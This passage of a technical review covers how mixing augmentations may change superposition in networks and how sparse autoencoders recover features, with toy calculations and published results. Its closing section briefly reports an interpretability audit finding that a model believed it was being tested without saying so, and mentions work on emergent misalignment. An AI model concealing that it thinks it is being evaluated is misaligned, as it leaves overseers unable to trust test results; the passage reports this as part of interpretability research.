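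The example of two features in one dimension gives a similar answer for a ReLU decoder. Suppose each feature has the value 1 with probability $p = 0.1$, independently of the other, and is otherwise 0. Without mixing, the expected squared error is 0.09 if the model drops one feature and 0.02 if the two share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions. When pairs of examples are blended equally, each feature is present almost twice as often but usually at half strength, and the errors become 0.045 and 0.018. Dropping a feature then gives about 2.5 times the error of sharing, compared with 4.5 times without mixing. Mixing also lowers the value of $p$ below which sharing gives the smaller error, from one third to about 0.23.

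Standard Mixup varies the weight, which makes the change in kurtosis much smaller. If $\lambda$ is uniformly distributed, the kurtosis over all blends is

$$\tilde\kappa = 0.9\,\kappa + 0.45 ,$$

so 10 becomes 9.45. At $\alpha=0.2$, a common setting for ImageNet, it rises slightly to about 10.2. Uneven blends have a higher variance than even ones, and pooling values with different variances makes the tails heavier. The clear reduction in kurtosis occurs only if $\lambda$ stays near one half.

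Mixup also leaves the correlation between any two linear features unchanged, because it multiplies their covariance and both variances by the same factor. But correlation does not determine how often features are active together. If two features each appear in a tenth of images and never in the same one, 2 per cent of equal blends of two images contain both at half strength. Storing the features in opposite directions causes no error on the original images but an expected squared error of 0.01 on the blends, which is still well below the 0.045 from dropping one feature.

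Many training images show a single labelled object, so features specific to different classes seldom occur together. Mixup makes them occur together, which may matter more for image classifiers than the change in kurtosis. Huang and Hahn found that features in a toy autoencoder overlapped when they were mutually exclusive. Overlap between class-specific features should therefore raise the loss more under mixup.

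### What cutting and pasting does

CutMix has almost no effect on the statistics of a small local feature. If the feature lies entirely inside or outside the pasted rectangle, its value comes from a single real image, so its frequency and kurtosis stay the same. They change only when the rectangle's edge runs through the feature. CutMix affects properties of the whole image, such as average brightness, more like Mixup does.

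Correlations between distant places do change. Let $s$ be the probability that two positions in the mixed image come from the same original. Features at those positions keep their variances, but their covariance is multiplied by $s$, and so is their correlation. For two randomly chosen positions,

$$s = \lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2 ,$$

which averages $2/3$ when $\lambda$ is uniform. For neighbouring positions $s$ is close to 1. CutMix therefore preserves the link between a dog's eye and its nose better than the link between its head and its tail.

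In the toy autoencoder, weaker correlations make features less likely to merge and reduce the benefit of constructive interference. CutMix should therefore leave the incentive to share almost unchanged for local features, but change which features share with each other. Like Mixup, CutMix can also put mutually exclusive features in the same example, and when CutMix does so, both features appear at full strength.

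### Information about the original images

In *FMix*, Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) found a difference between averaging and pasting that fits part of this calculation. They trained variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a random code and reconstruct the image from it, on either ordinary or mixed CIFAR-10 images. They then estimated how much information the codes carried about ordinary test images. FMix, the method they introduced, resembles CutMix but pastes irregular regions instead of rectangles.

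| Training images | Information about test images | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 78.1 | 0.256 |
| Mixup | 70.4 | 0.288 |
| CutMix | 83.2 | 0.254 |
| FMix | 83.7 | 0.255 |

The information estimates varied by less than 1 between repeated runs, so the differences between Mixup, unmixed training and the two pasting methods are reliable. Harris and colleagues' explanation is much as the calculation would suggest. When two images are pasted together, a neuron at a given position in a convolutional network usually receives information from only one of them, whereas Mixup blends both images at every position. They argue that Mixup therefore keeps a network from learning details specific to single examples.

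They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a prediction, to see whether classifiers differ in the same way. The total highlighting on test images averaged 146 for ordinary training, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix. They take the higher Mixup total as a sign that Mixup-trained networks base their decisions on more of their early features.

However, the amount of information in a code is a poor measure of superposition. A network can lose information by dropping features or by storing them with more interference, and the estimate does not distinguish between the two. Compared with unmixed training, the estimate was about 10 per cent lower after Mixup and 7 per cent higher after FMix, but these differences do not show whether more or fewer features share dimensions.

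### Which features a network learns

Mixing can also change how many features a network learns. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) studies images that each contain one of several useful features, some much rarer than others, and noise of varying strength. It compares ordinary training with CutMix and with Cutout, which blanks out part of an image without replacing it. With Cutout, the network learns some rare features that it misses in ordinary training, but Oh and Yun prove that it fits the images with extremely rare features without learning those features. With CutMix, the network learns even the extremely rare features, and it learns all features and noise patterns about equally, however rare or strong they are.

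*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022) also proves a result about Mixup, with $\lambda$ fixed at one half. When each class has two identifying features, ordinary training learns only one of them with high probability, while training on midpoints can learn both. The kurtosis calculation also gives its largest reduction at this weight, so midpoint mixing could both weaken the incentive to share dimensions and increase the number of features competing for them. Which effect is stronger would depend on the width of the layer. Neither proof measures overlap.

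Mixup may also shift a network from storing examples to storing features. Toy autoencoders memorise their training examples when trained on too few combinations of features, and Mixup provides new combinations at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested memorisation by replacing 20 per cent of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones. After ordinary training, a network got only 0.3 per cent of the corrupted labels wrong, so it had memorised nearly all of them. With Mixup at $\alpha = 8$, it got 86 per cent of them wrong, and its final error on test images was 6.4 per cent instead of 16.6. This is strong evidence that Mixup reduces memorisation of labels, but it does not show how the network arranged its features.

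### Interpretability after mixed training

The most direct study of mixing and interpretability has two versions, which use different measures. The preprint, *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023), compared networks on how well explanations of their predictions agreed with people, how faithful those explanations were to the network, and how many human-recognisable concepts the network contained. Networks trained on mixed examples were less interpretable, especially those trained with CutMix or SaliencyMix, a CutMix variant that takes the patch from a visually prominent part of the image.

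The count of concepts is the criterion closest to monosemanticity. But a drop in the count would not by itself show more superposition, because Bau and colleagues found that rotating the activations can also remove concept detectors.

The journal version, *Effects of mixed sample data augmentation on interpretability of neural networks* (Won, Bae and Kim, 2025), no longer counts concepts and leaves concept-based tests to future work. It relies on attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. EnergyPG is the share of a map's total weight that falls inside a box around the object. The effective heat ratio is a related measure of how well the map matches the object. A third measure, Inter-Model Deletion, adapts a common test of faithfulness to compare different networks. The test removes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how much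 the prediction worsens.

Won and colleagues also examined image mixing and label mixing separately, and their results suggest that label mixing is the main cause of lower interpretability. If so, the drop has little to do with the feature statistics calculated above, which depend only on the inputs.

CutMix sets labels by the area of the pasted patch, whatever the patch shows, and this could plausibly affect attribution maps. If a patch covers 40 per cent of the image and contains only grass from a picture of a dog, the label still becomes 40 per cent dog. Training on that label rewards the network for associating grass with dogs, so an attribution map might highlight more of the background.

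Yun and colleagues' report that CutMix improves localisation seems to contradict these findings. They used the regions a classifier highlighted to find objects in ImageNet pictures. The method succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time after ordinary training, 45.8 per cent after Mixup and 47.3 per cent after CutMix. On a dataset of bird photographs, CutMix raised the score by 5.4 points.

The two results can both be right because localisation and EnergyPG score maps differently. A map that highlights only a dog's nose gets a perfect EnergyPG score, since all its weight lies inside the dog's bounding box, but it locates the whole dog poorly. A map that covers the dog and some of the surrounding grass can do better at localisation and worse on EnergyPG. Neither measure depends on how many features a neuron responds to.

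### Does mixup make representations linear?

The kurtosis calculation assumes that averaging two inputs averages the feature's values. This holds for linear functions of the pixels, but there is no reason to expect it for a feature like "contains a dog", which a network computes through several non-linear layers. The average of a dog image and a cat image might activate both the dog and cat features weakly, only one of them, or neither.

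Mixup trains the output to change linearly between examples, so one might expect the hidden layers to become more linear too. Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues (2022), in *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?*, measured this in a Wide ResNet-28, a convolutional network, mainly on CIFAR-10. For pairs of test images, they compared a layer's response to the blend with the blend of its responses:

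$$\Big\lVert \hat f\big(\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2\big) - \lambda \hat f(x_1) - (1-\lambda)\hat f(x_2)\Big\rVert ,$$

where $\hat f$ is the layer's activation vector scaled to length one. A lower value indicates a more linear layer.

Standard Mixup made the first and last layers more linear than ordinary training did, but made several middle layers less linear. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that the middle layers compensate to preserve the non-linearity the network needs overall. When they also used an additional set of unlabelled images, training the network so that its output for a blend of images matched the blend of its outputs for the separate images, all layers became more linear than after ordinary training. Blending up to four images at once strengthened this effect.

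Scaling the vectors makes even a perfectly linear layer appear somewhat non-linear on this measure. Suppose such a layer gives two images perpendicular vectors of equal length. After scaling, the even blend of the two vectors has length 0.71, but the response to the blended image has length 1, so the score is 0.29 instead of zero. If Mixup pushes the representations of different images further apart, this score could rise without any change in linearity, which makes the finding for the middle layers less certain.

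*A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* shows theoretically that any method of mixing training examples acts directly as a penalty at the pixel level and on the first layer's parameters. The calculation is probably most accurate near the input and least reliable in deep layers, where most features of interest to interpretability researchers appear.

Manifold mixup avoids this problem for the layer where it mixes. If the hidden vector is $h = Wf$, then

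$$\lambda h + (1-\lambda)h' = W\big(\lambda f+(1-\lambda)f'\big),$$

so mixing hidden vectors averages the values of all linearly stored features, including abstract ones like "contains a dog". The layers after the mixing point receive features with the altered statistics, while the layers before it still process ordinary images.

Verma and colleagues claim that manifold mixup flattens representations, so that examples of the same class vary along fewer directions. They prove that if a layer has $m \ge C-1$ dimensions, where $C$ is the number of classes, a sufficiently flexible network can reach zero loss. At zero loss, the examples of each class vary along at most $m-C+1$ dimensions. With ten classes and nine dimensions, each class collapses to a single point, so the layer's output doesn't distinguish between examples of the same class. With 100 dimensions, a class can still vary along 91,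 so the theorem implies little flattening in wide layers.

They also measured the variation within each class in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. The singular values of a class's activations show how far its examples extend along different directions:

| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others | Share of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.7 | 78.7 | 60% |
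| Weight decay | 33.8 | 73.4 | 68% |
| Dropout | 28.8 | 77.5 | 73% |
| Mixup | 33.5 | 66.9 | 67% |
| Manifold mixup | 31.7 | 41.0 | 56% |

Manifold mixup reduced the sum of the smaller values by almost half. But it also reduced the largest value, so the smaller values' share of the total fell only from 60 to 56 per cent. Under Mixup, their share rose. Much of the apparent flattening is therefore a general shrinking of the activations. Rotating the activations would not change any of these numbers, so they cannot show whether the neurons became more monosemantic.

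### Why the prediction and the evidence need not conflict

The toy-model prediction applies to networks that reconstruct their inputs, but these studies trained classifiers on mixed labels. To label a blend correctly, a classifier has to estimate how much of each class it contains. A feature that only signals whether a dog is present is therefore not enough, and how strongly the feature activates becomes useful too. Mixed labels can thus change which features are important and how a network encodes them, even if the input statistics hardly change.

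A network could also store its features with less overlap and still produce worse attribution maps. For example, it might learn the grass around dogs as a feature with its own dimension. That would make the grass easy to identify in the network, but every prediction based on it would lower EnergyPG. Conversely, a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars can have attribution maps that fall within the object in both cases.

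With uniform weights, the kurtosis in the example falls only from 10 to 9.45. Even if the calculation held for deep features, the change in sharing might be too small to distinguish from normal variation between training runs.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have changed only the mixing and measured superposition. The simplest test would be to train toy autoencoders on blends of synthetic examples, whose true features are known. Fixing the mixing weight $\lambda$ at one half should noticeably reduce superposition, while drawing it uniformly should have much less effect on independent features. Groups of mutually exclusive features should respond more strongly, because mixing makes them occur together. A version of CutMix could take each block of features from one example or the other, which would preserve each feature's kurtosis and weaken only the correlations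 between blocks.

Feature dimensionality would not be enough to judge the result, because it does not measure whether a decoder can recover the features. Shi and colleagues define two measures that would help. The packing degree is the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy. The superposition benefit compares the reconstruction with that of the best representation of the same width without overlap. Both depend on the distribution of the feature values, so researchers would have to evaluate all the networks on the same unmixed examples to make the scores comparable.

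For image classifiers, the experiment should separate the effect of mixing images from the effect of softening labels. Networks with identical starting weights could train on mixed images with the label of the dominant image, ordinary images with softened labels, mixed images with softened labels, or ordinary images with ordinary labels. Label smoothing, which Won and colleagues also examined, is a standard way to soften labels without mixing images and would suit the second condition. Repeating each condition from several random starts would show how large the effects are compared with random variation between runs. Clarity and polysemanticity scores on unmixed images would measure the interpretability of the neurons directly. Comparing these scores with attribution maps from the same networks would show whether the two kinds of interpretability change together.

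## What sparse autoencoders recover, and how their data changes it

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual way to look for features in networks whose true features are unknown. If a change in the training data makes a network store its features differently, the SAE's units might reflect that change. But an SAE is also trained on data, and changing that data can change its units even if the network stays the same.

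### Two sets of training data

To train an SAE, researchers run the finished network over a collection of texts or images and record the activations of one layer. For *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), they used text from the Pile, a large public collection, and trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors. The reconstruction error that training reduces is

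$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\big\lVert h_\theta(x)-\hat h(x)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the collection, $h_\theta(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for input $x$, $\hat h(x)$ is the SAE's reconstruction, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

The network's own training data determine, through $\theta$, which features have directions and how much those directions overlap. The SAE's data, $\mathcal D$, determine how often each feature appears while the SAE learns. If $\mathcal D$ contains no computer code, a unit for programming errors does not reduce the loss, even if the network represents such errors well. No choice of $\mathcal D$ can reveal a feature that the network never learned. Klindt and colleagues' theory of feature recovery therefore requires every feature to matter for the task on which the network was trained.

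The data used to train an SAE can differ considerably from the data it is later applied to. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million units on the GPT-4o base model's activations over about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then applied it to chat conversations in versions of the model that had received further training. The SAE could not have learned a separate unit for a feature that first arose in that further training.

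### Correlated features and too few active units

Researchers also choose L0, the average number of SAE units active per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that if L0 is too low, the SAE blends correlated features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest toy model has five features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each is active in 40 per cent of inputs, so two are active on average. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated among themselves. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly. They then started another SAE at this correct solution but set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. The units for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature. With a correlation of −0.4, the component was negative, and with zero correlation, there was no blending.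 The features do not overlap, so the blending comes entirely from the SAE.

A smaller example shows why blending lowers the error. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and a value of 1 when active. Each occurs alone in 20 per cent of inputs, and both occur together in another 20 per cent. The SAE has two units but may use only one at a time. With one unit per feature, it misses a feature whenever both are present, so the expected squared error is 0.2. Tilting the first unit's direction by an angle $\theta$ towards the second feature changes the error to

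$$0.2\,\big[\sin^2\theta + (1-\sin 2\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the new error on inputs that contain only the first feature, and the second is the error on inputs that contain both. The total reaches its minimum of 0.076 at about 32 degrees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a similar two-feature model that the correct solution is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low.

The effect was large in a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have picked the wrong one. Every unit in the trained SAE blended features at this L0, whereas many units were still correct when L0 was too high. Raising L0 to the correct value later in training did not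 fully fix the problem.

The correct L0 for an SAE is the number of features active on an average input, so it depends on the SAE's training data. An L0 that suits one corpus may be too low for another in which more features are active at once. If so, an SAE trained on the second corpus with that L0 would contain more units that blend features, even though the network is the same.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a rough indicator of it, the average overlap between the units' directions. In the toy models, this overlap was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the units identified known concepts best at around the same value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap can be almost flat above the correct L0, so it is more useful for ruling out low values than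 for finding the exact one.

An SAE with too few units has a related problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 units for the 50 features, it blended some of the features that lacked their own unit into the units it had, even at the best L0. In a real network, a blended unit is hard to interpret because the blend may come from the SAE or from the network, since constructive interference can lead the network to place correlated features close together.

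### Features that imply one another

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another, as "starts with ab" implies "starts with a". Suppose both features have perpendicular directions, $w_a$ and $w_{ab}$, and a value of 1. On a word such as "about", the SAE can use one unit for each, or a single unit whose direction combines them:

$$w_a + w_{ab} = \sqrt2\;\frac{w_a+w_{ab}}{\sqrt2}.$$

The combined unit gives the same reconstruction but reduces the number of active units from two to one and their total activity from 2 to 1.41. A limit or penalty on activity therefore favours it. The unit for "a" then does not activate on words that begin with "ab", so it looks like a detector for the letter but has arbitrary gaps.

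An example from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, shows this happening as the dictionary, the SAE's set of units, grows. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The table shows how often the main unit for "a" was active on inputs with four longer prefixes, in per cent:

| Units in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
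|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |

In the larger SAE, separate units covered most of the inputs that the main unit missed, and their directions had a substantial component along the "a" direction.

Feature splitting is the replacement of a broad unit by several narrower ones. Peng and colleagues found that splitting did not continue without limit. If it had, the list of features would have depended only on how many units the researcher chose. Recovery of the "a" feature fell as the SAE grew but rose again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active units as the largest, which suggests that much of the splitting came from setting L0 too low.

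Other results are consistent with this. In three hierarchies of labelled features (prefixes, places and species), average recovery at every level was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 units. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a close match in every larger SAE. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad units as smaller ones, plus many more narrow ones. All of this evidence comes from two embedding models, and nobody knows whether splitting reverses in the same way in chat models.

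### Rare features

In an SAE, as in the toy autoencoder, leaving out a feature raises the loss roughly in proportion to how often the feature occurs. A small dictionary will therefore usually lack units for rare features.

Peng and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$ in the SAE's data. An SAE with $m$ units and close to the lowest possible error recovers feature $i$ if

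$$p_i \;\ge\; C\sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the features that would be left over if the SAE gave its $m$ units to the most common ones. The theorem assumes that L0 is right and that every feature sometimes occurs without any given other one. A separate version covers features that imply one another.

If frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha > 1$, the number of features that the theorem guarantees an SAE will recover grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an SAE needs eight times as many units to double that number. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the value for word frequencies, the guaranteed number stops growing with $m$. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, so the order in which features appear is more informative than the guaranteed number.

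An SAE can miss most features even when its dictionary is large enough to hold them all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features with random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active per input, and their frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16. Each SAE had 3,200 units and the correct L0. All four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

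So few features can account for so much variance because some occur far more often than others. In this distribution, the most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all activity, and the rarer half produce less than 1 per cent. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer half with little increase in its loss.

When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. TopK keeps a fixed number of units active on every input, whereas the others let the number vary. Recovery therefore depended on the type of autoencoder as well as on how common the features were.

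### When an SAE can recover the true features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses an SAE that uses the same matrix to read activations and to reconstruct them, without biases. The network stores independent features as $h = Wf$, in antipodal pairs or polygons like those in the toy autoencoder. According to its main theorem, one of the best solutions uses the network's own feature directions:

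$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f).$$

This is the toy autoencoder's readout without the bias, so the SAE has the same interference. Suppose one feature has its own dimension and a value of 0.5, while two others share the second dimension, pointing in opposite directions with values of 1.0 and 0.8. The hidden vector is $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the SAE outputs values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive.

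Feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same hidden vector in this case, so no decoder, including the SAE, could distinguish the two inputs from the activations alone. The SAE's error is partly avoidable when the features form a triangle. For true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it reports 0.3, 0 and 0, which do not reproduce the hidden vector, whereas 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce it exactly. A method that searches for the best sparse combination, such as Olshausen and Field's algorithm, could find those values, although they are still not the true ones. More generally, according to Shi and colleagues, such a search can work in a layer whose width is roughly proportional to the number of active features, whereas a single linear readout that has to work for every combination needs a width nearly proportional to the square of that number.

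Recovery becomes exact as $S$, the probability that a feature is absent, approaches 1, if no two directions overlap positively. As with the toy autoencoder, this requires the expected number of active features to be small. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 active units is roughly right, language models are far from meeting this condition.

The theory also omits any penalty or limit on activity. Without one, an SAE with two units per neuron, one for positive and one for negative values, can reproduce every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about the features. In practice, the penalty or limit therefore has to select the right directions, but it also causes blending and absorption.

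For features that are not extremely sparse, the paper proposes weighting the errors of individual neurons:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \Gamma\,(h-\hat h)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \Gamma=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_m).$$

More polysemantic neurons get smaller weights $\gamma_i$, so interference in them has less influence on what the SAE learns. The paper reports that this weighting made SAE units more monosemantic in several settings. It should help most when some neurons are much more polysemantic than others. If all neurons are equally polysemantic, the weights are equal and the method changes nothing.

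### The same network with different text

Peng and colleagues also tested how much an SAE's training text matters. They split a collection of datasets containing 90 million texts once by whether each dataset drew on Wikipedia and once at random. Using the same embedding models throughout, they trained SAEs with 16,384 units on each part and on the whole collection. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions in one SAE matched a direction in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the theorem predicts.

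Random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach such a similarity, so the SAEs clearly found something in common. But some pairs also shared training texts, because one SAE was trained on the whole collection and the other on part of it. Peng and colleagues' comparison with principal component analysis, where at most 15 per cent of directions matched, probably exaggerates the stability of SAEs. Principal components with nearly equal variance can rotate into one another after a tiny change in the data, so few of them would match even between very similar collections.

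A better baseline is a pair of SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained such SAEs, with about 131,000 units each, on activations from Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only 30 per cent of their features (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). Peng and colleagues used a different network and dictionary size, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a low match between SAEs trained on different corpora may have little to do with the corpora. The type of SAE also matters, since SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activity agreed more across random starts than TopK SAEs did.

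The amount of text also affects reproducibility. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with far less activation data than large projects use, but that more data makes separate runs more likely to find the same features. An SAE that reconstructs well may therefore still need more training data before its dictionary can be reliably compared with another.

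Whether specialised or general text is better for training an SAE depends on the purpose. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared SAEs for GPT-2 small on a test with ambiguous words. SAEs trained on general web text had higher recall, meaning they missed fewer of the cases they should have detected, while those trained on sentences like the ones in the test had higher precision, meaning they made fewer false detections. This held at three dictionary sizes.

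### Monosemanticity scores by width and sparsity

For images, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* measured how dictionary size affects a monosemanticity score, defined as the activation-weighted similarity of the images that activate a unit. The SAEs were trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images, while CLIP itself was trained on images and captions. The table shows the highest score of any unit at one of CLIP's middle layers, by the number of units per neuron. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of their dictionary, which encourages broad features there.

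| Type of SAE | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The gain from extra width is hard to interpret because the maximum score tends to rise with the number of units, even if the typical unit is no better. A wide dictionary is also more likely to contain a unit that responds to a few nearly identical pictures, which is enough for a score close to 1.

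The paper found that sparser activity also raised the monosemanticity scores, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too little activity ruins the units. Both findings can be true because the score depends only on the images that activate a unit. A unit for French poetry with a negative component of Harry Potter would still respond mainly to French poetry. The blending would appear in the unit's direction, which the score does not measure, so a study of how data affect superposition needs to examine the directions as well.

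### Random baselines

Several widely used scores hardly change when parts of the SAE are random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which they had frozen either the encoder or the directions at random values. In a third version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Across several types of SAE, the scores were close:

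| Test | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic rating of how well a description fits a unit | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions in the nearly frozen version can still move substantially toward features. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Even when the directions are completely frozen, the encoder can learn when to activate each unit, so a unit may respond to a single topic although its direction is arbitrary. Good scores therefore do not show that an SAE has found the network's feature directions,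 or that the fully trained directions are meaningless.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models gave similar automatic interpretability scores and reconstruction errors. A transformer with random weights still starts from a different vector for each token, so an SAE could find units for individual words in it. Because the network has learned nothing, any structure in those units comes from its architecture and the text used to train the SAE. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the features are, since an untrained network should have few abstract ones.

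### Isolating the network's training data

Peng and colleagues held the network fixed and varied the SAE's text. To find the effect of the network's own training data, researchers would have to vary that data and hold the SAE's text fixed. They could train two networks from the same starting weights on corpora that differ in one statistic, such as how often a set of topics appears, and then train an SAE on each network's activations from the same third corpus. Published models are a poor substitute because they differ in both training data and training methods, as Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out when comparing models of different sizes in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*

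Two separately trained networks may arrange the same features differently, so comparing the SAEs' directions would not work, but researchers could match units that are active on the same texts. They would need to train each SAE from several random starts, since Paulo and Belrose showed how much the start alone can change the units it learns. They should also try several values of L0, because the right one may differ between the networks. SAEs for the untrained network would show which units the text produces without any learning by the network.

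Suppose two networks differ in how common a topic was in their training data, and the topic gets its own SAE unit at a smaller dictionary size in the network where it was more common. If the topic was equally common in both SAEs' training data, the difference must come from the networks. This would not show that the topic is in less superposition, because a longer feature direction also contributes more to the SAE's loss, which makes a separate unit worthwhile at a smaller dictionary size. A further test could measure how well a decoder recovers the topic when other features are active. Training extra SAEs on each network's own corpus would show how much the choice of text adds to the difference.

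### Where the method stands

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with direct practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's long-term aim had been to break models down into interpretable components. The team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. Lindsey's reasons concern the needs of safety work, so the change is not in itself a judgement on SAEs.

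*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another learns to reconstruct the vector from the description. When the researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such descriptions can be more useful than a list of SAE units for finding out what a model is representing at a given moment. However, they do not supply feature directions, which are needed to measure how much features overlap, so studying superposition in real networks still requires a method that finds those directions.
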